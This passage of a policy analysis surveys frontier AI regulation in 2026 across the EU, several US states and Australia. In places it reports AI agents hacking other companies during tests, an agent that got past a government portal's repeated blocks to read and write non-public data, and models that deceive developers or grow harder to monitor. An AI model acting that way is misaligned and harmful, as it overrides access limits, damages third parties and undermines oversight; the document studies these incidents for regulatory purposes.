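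Guidance of this kind has more force than it would under British safety law, because signatories to the safety chapter agree to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. It is less clear whether a research report counts as such guidance. A regulator could issue guidance within weeks of learning about a new danger. But like the commentary to the American sentencing guidelines, this guidance bypasses the process that produced the original text. A marginal-risk policy as important as this one should eventually go into the code.

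The Commission can also change how many companies the safety chapter covers by amending the compute threshold under Article 51. Parliament and national governments then have three months, extendable by another three, to object. The chairs had assumed that the chapter would cover only about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years and asked for a higher threshold, a quick procedure for companies to contest their classification, or criteria based on capabilities. If the threshold stays the same, the AI Office could have to read reports on many models that are nowhere near the frontier, leaving it less time to review the few frontier models.

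### Who can raise an alarm

The Act created three advisory bodies around the AI Office. The scientific panel has the most direct role in an emergency. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classified as such. The Commission may then use its investigative powers. If the panel needs information from a provider for its work, it can also ask the Commission to demand it.

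| Body | Members | What it can start | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Alerts about models, and reasoned requests for the Commission to demand information | Recommendations to the Commission, but no public alert |
| Advisory forum | Companies, civil society and academics | Opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them | Two meetings |
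| AI Board | One representative from each member state | Opinions on its own initiative | Assessment of the code in 2025, and ten meetings |

The panel had met for the first time by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission was using the panel's recommendations, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. The absence of a public alert is less worrying than it looks, because the year's main incidents were already widely reported and the Commission was already asking about them. An alert will be more useful when a panel member notices something that neither the developer nor the press has reported.

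Article 90 does not require the Commission to explain publicly why it has ignored an alert. America's clean air committee has a stronger formal position, since the EPA must give reasons when it rejects the committee's advice on an important point. A similar duty would be a small burden on the Commission, because it could keep technical details confidential and still disclose that it had received an alert and what it had decided.

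The advisory forum is at an earlier stage. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that its second meeting, on 16 November, adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from a civil society group and one from a Portuguese AI company. Members also discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. Two days later, the AI Board approved rules for electing its own chair to a two-year term. The leaders of all three bodies have begun to discuss how to divide their work, which is necessary because all three can now claim an interest in the same models.

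### Who signed and who did not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki also lists IBM and the German company Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. As of January 2026, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

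Most of the leading Western developers have therefore signed the code, which is a good result for a voluntary document. But refusing to sign has had few consequences so far. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to both Meta and Google, but the Commission could not fine anybody for breaching them until August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

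The Act does not specify what "alternative adequate means" would look like. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company outside the code could compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warned that such companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A year later the AI Office seemed to expect something similar. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way".

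If he is right, the code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. This is sensible, because officials can't invent a separate standard for each company. But it fits less easily with the wording of the Act, which requires a company outside the code to satisfy Articles 53 and 55, not the code's chapters. A developer with a safer method that differs completely from the code's should be able to show that it complies with the Act, and the first dispute with a large non-signatory may well be about this.

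### The first months of enforcement

Until the AI Office gained its powers in August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, and Anthropic came under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier AI cybersecurity risks* quotes a Commission spokesman who promised to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office had its powers.

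Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a company. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, it can open a dialogue with the company and make the company's promises binding. Fines for failings such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

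The powers took effect on 2 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during tests. Commission officials said both developers had told them about the incidents before making them public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). This is modest evidence that the reporting system works, at least for companies that have signed the code and for incidents too large to hide.

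According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. The first went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests.

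A request does not imply that a company has broken the law, but in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to a report summarised by Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor. That is a good question under this code because a developer that can no longer monitor a model reliably may also have lost its reason for calling the risk acceptable, and would then have to update its report.

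By early December the Commission had announced no fine, compulsory evaluation or order to withdraw a model. Some campaigners wanted it to move faster. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". In the autumn three other groups asked European leaders in an open letter to use the full range of powers. They also asked them to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

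Four months is a short time for a first investigation, and a fine that a court later annulled would damage the regime more than a slow start. The letter's point about checking claims is stronger, because a regulator that only asks questions learns only what the developer has measured and chosen to write down. The Hugging Face attack involved behaviour that OpenAI had not anticipated in its own test, so no questionnaire would have uncovered it beforehand.

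The AI Office needs staff to check claims, and the chairs had called for 100 in its safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. In 2026 the office had more than 140, of whom just over 40 worked in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. The chairs also pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading researchers by paying more and hiring faster, although it had no regulations to enforce. In the Omnibus, the Council of the EU (2026) and Parliament agreed that the Commission should give the office adequate staff and money, but they put this in the non-binding preamble and set no figure.

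The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the office's lead scientific adviser. According to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse while leveraging its potential for cyber defence*, it also plans to fund a European capacity for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, which it expects to be working in 2027. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the developers, an idea Schuett and his colleagues had already suggested. Even a unit of 40 could spare two or three people for each frontier company.

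## State laws in the United States, 2024 to 2026

Many of the developers that the AI Office supervises are headquartered in California. In August 2024, the month the EU's AI Act came into force, California's legislature passed its own bill for frontier developers, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He has since signed one law that holds developers to safety standards they write themselves, and another that lets the state designate expert auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. In November 2026 his administration recommended compulsory standards.

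### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause, or help somebody cause, a "critical harm" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

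The bill left the details to officials, who could have changed them without a vote of the legislature each time. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, would have written guidance on preventing critical harms, set rules for the audits, and annually updated the definition of the models covered. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect. Its members would have included experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, along with people from the AI industry and the open-source community.

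Developers had to "consider" the agency's guidance, along with industry best practice and advice from federal bodies, but did not have to follow it. This duty to take guidance into account is the weakest form of real legal effect. In the invented case, the developer could have read the agency's recommendation to use the two-group comparison, rejected it and used its virologists instead. The guidance would still have had some indirect force, because after an accident the state's attorney general could have argued that a developer taking reasonable care would have followed it.

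In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public false confidence. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a company used its model for critical decisions or for something trivial. He said rules for such a young technology had to be adaptable and based on evidence.

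Governor Newsom was right that California's SB 1047 would miss dangerous small models. The agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million minimum training cost, so it could never have extended the bill to a cheap model, however dangerous. His complaint that the bill was not adaptable is weaker, because the bill required officials to revise the definition of a covered model every year. Legislators could have addressed much of his objection by letting the agency add models based on test results.

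### A standard that the developer writes

Newsom asked a group of AI researchers for advice instead, and they reported in June 2025. That September he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their model weights, work with outside evaluators and approach national and international standards. The law does not create a Board of Frontier Models or impose a general duty of reasonable care.

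The law then makes the company's own promises binding. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). At the revenue Reuters reported last summer, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit probably deter a large developer more than the penalty does.

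Under SB 53, if a developer's framework promises, for example, two weeks of questioning by virologists before each release and the developer skips them, the state has to prove only that the developer broke its promise. The promise is therefore about as binding as a British "shall". But the developer can rewrite the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and when it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change. The standard is therefore strictly binding and very quick to revise, but the company it binds controls the revisions.

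A developer could therefore weaken its framework under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. The law also gives careful companies a reason to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking a precise commitment but usually not a vague one. A rule against materially false or misleading statements limits this only slightly, because a vague promise can be true.

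GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53's first year, presents the law's design as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that regulate AI early may entrench bad rules and those that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies use their expertise to design precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a chance to check it. That was a reasonable place to start in 2025, when officials had little evidence.

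But legislators gave the state few ways to check compliance. Every three months, developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, and the law protects employees who report dangers. An earlier draft also required an annual independent audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The enacted law does not require one.

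### The yearly review of definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology. The department must take account of federal and international thresholds, consult people in industry and academia, and look for definitions that companies can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. It then sends its recommendations to the legislature.

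The department cannot change a definition itself, although the agency could have done so under SB 1047. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January, both houses still have to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it, and a California statute normally takes effect the following January. This gives elected politicians control over which companies the law covers, but a year is a long delay given how fast frontier AI is developing.

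The clause also does not require the Department of Technology to review the definition of a "critical safety incident" each year, although this definition has caused the most trouble. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most of the categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 fit these categories poorly. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as setting a high bar for what companies must report.

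### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop this ban and replace most of the bill with wording close to SB 53's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen find it similar to California's, except that companies must report incidents within 72 hours and publish more detailed frameworks.

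New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and gave it power to write rules under the Act. No Californian agency has a comparable power over developers' frameworks. Without waiting for the legislature, the office could, for example, tell developers how to describe their tests so that readers can compare them. The department already writes technical rules for the companies it supervises, such as the cybersecurity requirements it issued in 2017 and substantially revised in 2023. Six years between such revisions would be far too long for a standard on testing AI models.

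Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which mostly copies California's duties but adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Developers must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

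Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase as open-ended as the AI Act's "state of the art". There may be little accepted practice to follow for now, since business groups told California's legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". Illinois's attorney general and its emergency management agency may read the full reports, but the California committee's analysis mentions no role for them in setting auditing standards. The first auditors will therefore strongly influence what an audit involves.

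An audit of this kind mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework promises the virologists' test, the auditor can confirm that the virologists spent two weeks on it, but has much less basis for objecting that the company should have promised something better.

### How SB 813 lost its force

California's SB 813 shows how a binding design can become voluntary. It began in 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, but Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a plan for private AI regulators, similar to the licensed regulators Hadfield and Clark had proposed. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists eight amended versions before the bill became law on 9 September 2026.

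Under the bill's first version dealing with AI, the attorney general would have designated private organisations for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. Each designated organisation would have certified models that met its requirements and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer did. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification would have been a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. For example, if a certified model had helped somebody release a pathogen and the victims had sued, the developer could have defeated the claim by showing that the model's certificate was valid at the time.

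The next version replaced this defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The victims could have won by proving, for example, that the company knew about the danger and hid it from the certifier. The attorney general would also have set minimum requirements for the certifiers' plans and rules on conflicts of interest.

This presumption would have given developers limited protection, because people who sue for negligence normally bear the burden of proving carelessness anyway. But a jury would have heard that the law presumed the company to be careful, and lawyers on both sides would have taken that into account when negotiating a settlement. The Senate's appropriations committee worried that the presumption would complicate trials, costing the state about $10,500 for each extra day in court.

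The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. It argued that private bodies could adjust their requirements as technology and risks changed, unlike "static regulatory regimes", and compared these bodies to the private board that sets American accounting standards. Legal protection would have given developers a reason to accept these requirements voluntarily. But developers would have paid the certifiers and could have chosen among them, so a certifier might have attracted customers by being lenient, and its certificate would then have protected a careless company in court.

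### From a state commission to a list of auditors

By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. Instead, a new state commission would have designated "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to certify models. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists opponents from several sides, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California. The last group's members represent people who sue companies, so they had reason to dislike the earlier presumption. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the new version "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, because a developer would have had to pay for a certificate, and risk losing it, without any stated legal protection in return.

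The text of 16 June 2026 moved the writing of standards to the commission itself. Its seven members would have included representatives of AI businesses, workers and civil society, an academic expert on AI safety and the attorney general. The commission would have written "minimum compliance standards", which set out how auditors should check whether an AI system met the requirements of state law, and "advanced safety standards", which recognised systems that substantially exceeded those requirements and followed emerging best practice. It would have had to review every standard at least once a year, and outside experts could have submitted advanced standards for it to consider.

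Both kinds of standard were voluntary, since under the bill failing to comply with one would not in itself create liability. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, still praised the division of labour, arguing that technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect, whereas a permanent commission could keep revising them.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, while established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists. It also asked whether the standards were advice or would in practice become regulation without the usual public notice, evidence and judicial review. Developers might well have treated even a voluntary state standard as compulsory if customers and insurers asked for it. TechNet added that Ohio and Connecticut were planning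 similar schemes, so companies might face several incompatible versions of best practice.

On 1 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that addressed some of these complaints. Encode, an advocacy group, had asked the committee to let the legislature choose some of the commissioners, and the amendments gave each house one appointment. They also required the commission to review its standards "regularly" instead of at least once a year, because the committee feared that as standards accumulated, the commission would be reviewing them constantly. That risk was real, but EPA's record on clean air shows that a regulator can fall far behind even with a fixed deadline, and without one it is much harder to prove in court that a regulator is late.

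The enacted law omits the commission and the two kinds of standard. The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs after judging their expertise, independence and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which partly answers the objection about seven commissioners. But each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods for testing models, so no public body has to decide what a safe model is.

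| Version of SB 813 | Who decides what a model must achieve | What certification or an audit does for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| First AI text, 2025 | Private organisations that the attorney general designates | Provides a defence to claims for injury or damage |
| Revised text, 2025 | The same, under the attorney general's minimum requirements | Creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
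| January 2026 | IVOs that a state commission designates | No stated legal protection |
| June 2026 | The commission, through two kinds of standard | No stated legal protection |
| Enacted, September 2026 | IVOs, using methods they propose to the agency | Relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive |

The law expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, an auditor's examination of the model under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq calls this clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. In the pathogen case, the jury would hear about the audit and decide how much weight to give it, as it probably could have without the clause. The audit might help the victims if the auditor had warned the company about the danger and the company had released the model anyway.

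Opposition from both business groups and consumer lawyers helps explain why so little of the original bill survived. A strong legal benefit for certified companies would have worried lawyers for injured people, but without one, developers had little reason to welcome another inspection. While legislators were weakening the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for compulsory third-party testing of the most capable models and for power to block the release of unsafe ones, comparing the models to aircraft.

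### The register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the public could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework". Neither law requires an audit, despite the report's title. AB 1405 regulates the auditors, and SB 813 gives the best of them an official designation.

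From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer to check whether a company's internal controls meet the requirements of Californian law on AI. They may not review their own earlier work, or take any job in which a financial or personal interest would impair their objectivity. Anyone who was responsible for a developer's safety tests must wait 12 months before auditing those tests. Auditors must report the scope, results and limitations of each audit, how to fix any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. They must keep the evidence for at least ten years so that investigators can consult it after an accident. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration.

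An early text reproduced by LegiPlex covered only audits required by state statute. California had no such requirement, so at first the register would have regulated nobody. The final definition also covers voluntary audits. The first steady demand for California-designated auditors may come from Illinois, where a large developer that needs an auditor could reasonably prefer one with that designation.

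### Executive Order N-9-26

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered his officials to implement them faster. SB 813 had given the Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves that deadline forward eight months, to 1 May 2027. The deadline for the auditors' register is 1 December 2027, although Mondaq's summary of the order gives it as 1 May 2027 in one place.

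The order also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four possible changes to the law:

- Large frontier developers would have IVOs working in their offices.
- IVOs would verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file.
- Every frontier model would need a "kill switch" that an IVO had checked.
- Developers would have to report more incidents in which they lost control of a model.

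Newsom was reconsidering the kill switch, a measure he had vetoed two years earlier as part of SB 1047. That summer's hacking incidents had given him better evidence that it might be necessary.

### The November recommendations

The agency worked with four outside experts, listed in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Regulatory Markets*, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The report is dated 16 November, the deadline, and Newsom's office released it two days later.

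It recommends restoring much of what SB 813 lost. The state would set baseline safety, security and transparency standards that developers would have to meet during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes these standards as binding on all AI companies. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, relaying an Anadolu news agency report) describes them as applying to the major developers of advanced models. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, keep assessing the models and give regulators their full findings.

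This would separate the parts of a standard that change slowly from those that change quickly. For example, the state might require that a model give beginners no significant help with biological weapons. An IVO could first test for this with the two-group comparison, then replace that test once models could operate laboratory software, without a new regulation. The developer would no longer choose its own test. A statute would still need to specify what happens when one IVO passes a model that another would have failed, because otherwise developers will look for the lenient one.

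CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, under the recommendations, the state might assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. It quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Assignment would remove much of this pressure, though auditors would still depend on the companies for access and information. The state could also revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or technical skill.

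In an emergency, state officials could order a developer to shut down a model at once. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Each shutdown would trigger a review in which the Office of Emergency Services investigates and updates its safety guidance.

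A shutdown order cannot reach copies of a model whose weights are already public, so the report's other proposals, including testing during development, are also needed. The report also proposes letting the state limit the use of AI to design more capable AI, requiring companies to disclose how much computing power they use for this, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

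None of this is binding yet. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Before the legislature decides what to require, a court may therefore decide how careful a developer should have been.

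### How far Washington can stop the states

President Trump's administration has tried several ways to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI regulations, according to The American Bazaar. Under the same order, states with laws the administration considered too burdensome could lose some federal broadband money. In a framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to let federal law override state AI rules, Tech Jack Solutions reports. Congress had not passed such a law by November.

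An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Unless Congress acts, or a federal agency uses a power Congress has already given it, the task force has to persuade judges that a state law is unconstitutional. It could argue that a state may not burden business across the country, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. New York's and Illinois's laws would be harder to defend than California's, because many leading AI developers are based in California and the other two states are mostly regulating companies based elsewhere.

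Freedom of speech may be a better argument against SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. Frontier developers could make a similar objection to publishing their views on catastrophic risk, although descriptions of security measures and test results are more factual than opinions on hate speech. A law requiring a safety test mainly regulates what a company does, so a compulsory standard might be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a duty to publish a framework.

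A federal statute is the more serious threat, though its effect would depend on the wording. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. Congress could instead forbid states from regulating how companies develop AI models, which would probably void the frameworks, the Illinois audits and any shutdown power. If Congress did this without creating a federal body to set standards, only voluntary promises like those in September's White House accord would remain. A draft House bill would have a federal body license IVOs. If it passed, California's work on criteria for IVOs might still be useful.

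Frontier developers have less reason than other AI businesses to complain about conflicting state laws, because the California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. But adaptable standards would give developers more reason to complain over time. If New York's financial regulator, California's IVOs and Illinois's auditors each revise their requirements every year, a developer could face three different tests for the same model. The states could reduce the problem by recognising one another's auditors, or by agreeing on a common test while keeping their own enforcement powers.

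The possibility that Congress or the courts will overturn state AI laws can weaken those laws even if it never happens. An auditor may hesitate to hire specialists for work that Congress could eliminate, and an agency with a small budget may choose mild rules to avoid a lawsuit. Legislators have some reason to separate a statute's essential duties from those more open to legal challenge, so that a court can strike down the latter and leave the essential duties in force.

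States would also keep some influence as customers. In March 2026 Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest", but purchasing rules are among the hardest state rules for the federal government to override. Trump's December 2025 order excluded them from its proposal for Congress to override state AI laws. California could require sellers to show that an IVO had tested their models, and could change the required test whenever it renewed a contract. A developer that did not want the state's business could still release its model to everyone else without meeting the requirement.

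## National plans for binding standards in 2026

On 10 November 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for compulsory safety and security standards for every frontier AI developer that operates in the country, and for a new regulator to enforce them. The standards would cover more developers than a purchasing rule, which affects only those that want to sell to the government. The announcement came five months after an AI agent broke into one of his government's websites.

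### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent got into a government portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked the agent several times before the agent found another way in, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. It could then read non-public files and write data to an internal server. The evidence so far suggests it took no personal information.

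OpenAI told the government only in September, by emailing a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the company has apologised for taking months to identify and disclose the problem. Reporting deadlines in the EU's code start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a similar deadline would not have prevented all of this delay unless the law also required monitoring.

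Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm and its company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

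Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. A company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures against bribery, and the government publishes guidance on what those might be. If the AI offence worked the same way, a safety standard would probably become the main evidence of what counted as reasonable steps, even if the law did not give it that role.

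### From existing laws to a new regulator

The November plan was a large change of policy. Ed Husic had worked on compulsory guardrails for AI as industry minister, but that work ended when he lost the post in May 2025. According to the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, the government spent 15 months and $200,000 convening an expert body to advise it on AI, then scrapped the body in February 2026. The government decided to rely on existing laws and created a $29.9 million AI Safety Institute.

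In July 2026 Albanese promised national AI standards. The Office of AI opened on 15 July to design them and put them into law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes requirements for data centres' energy and water use and protections for Australian creators. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) reports that Andrew Charlton, a member of the government, said in July that "every relevant agency and regulator" would pursue AI safety under existing laws, with new powers where necessary. The government learned of the Medicare incident two months later, and by November it wanted a specialist regulator.

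Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists six obligations in the announcement. Each frontier developer would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of its models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
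- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change.

The first five resemble duties in the EU's code and in American state laws. But the third goes further than California's SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they work with outside evaluators but does not require them to give any evaluator access. Under the Australian plan, the regulator could penalise a company that refused an evaluation, and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

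The sixth obligation is meant to make the regime adaptable, but the word "respond" is ambiguous. Suppose the institute replaces the two-group comparison with a test of whether a model can run laboratory software by itself. If "respond" means "comply", every developer has to run the new test. But a developer could also respond by writing to the regulator to explain why it still prefers the two-group comparison. The bill's drafters will have to choose between these meanings.

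### What Parliament's committee added

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had written to Albanese on 12 October recommending measures that matched all six obligations. Its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair signed the letter, which gives the plan a better chance of surviving a change of government. They also wanted any company that trains frontier models in Australia to be required to give the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, early access to new models.

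Few, if any, of the leading models are trained in Australia, so this condition would have little effect at first. The government hopes to attract training partly because it expects to have more "access and influence" with companies that train there. But competing for developers' investment also gives it a reason to keep its standards mild, so the bill should make it hard for ministers to weaken standards in exchange for investment.

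The committee's final report, due by 30 November, makes 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wants evaluators inside each developer with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. Companies that train abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia then wouldn't have to send a team to every office in California, but its standard would depend on how well other governments fund their institutes. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

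The committee also wants to extend "limited-use protections", which restrict how regulators can use a company's reports of its own incidents. Regulators could not penalise a company based on the report itself, but they could investigate separately and penalise it for what they found. In the Medicare case, they would have had to rely on evidence such as the portal's own logs. Without this protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to delay a report or keep it vague. But the protection could also allow a company to escape a penalty if the only evidence of an incident was on its own computers. It is probably worth having, as long as it covers only companies that report on time.

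### What Australia has not decided

The government's announcement leaves most of the difficult drafting for later. The government expects to publish more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce a bill in 2027.

| Subject | What the government has announced | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The rules cover developers of the most sophisticated models | Whether to define them by compute, capability, revenue or something else |
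| Evaluation | Developers must allow independent evaluation | How much access evaluators get, and how the law protects trade secrets |
| Incidents | Developers must notify the government "rapidly" | What counts as an incident, and how long a company has |
| Penalties | They will be "significant" | The amounts, and whether directors are personally liable |
| Revision | Developers must respond to updated standards | Who writes and approves the updates |
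| Start | A bill in 2027 | When the duties begin |

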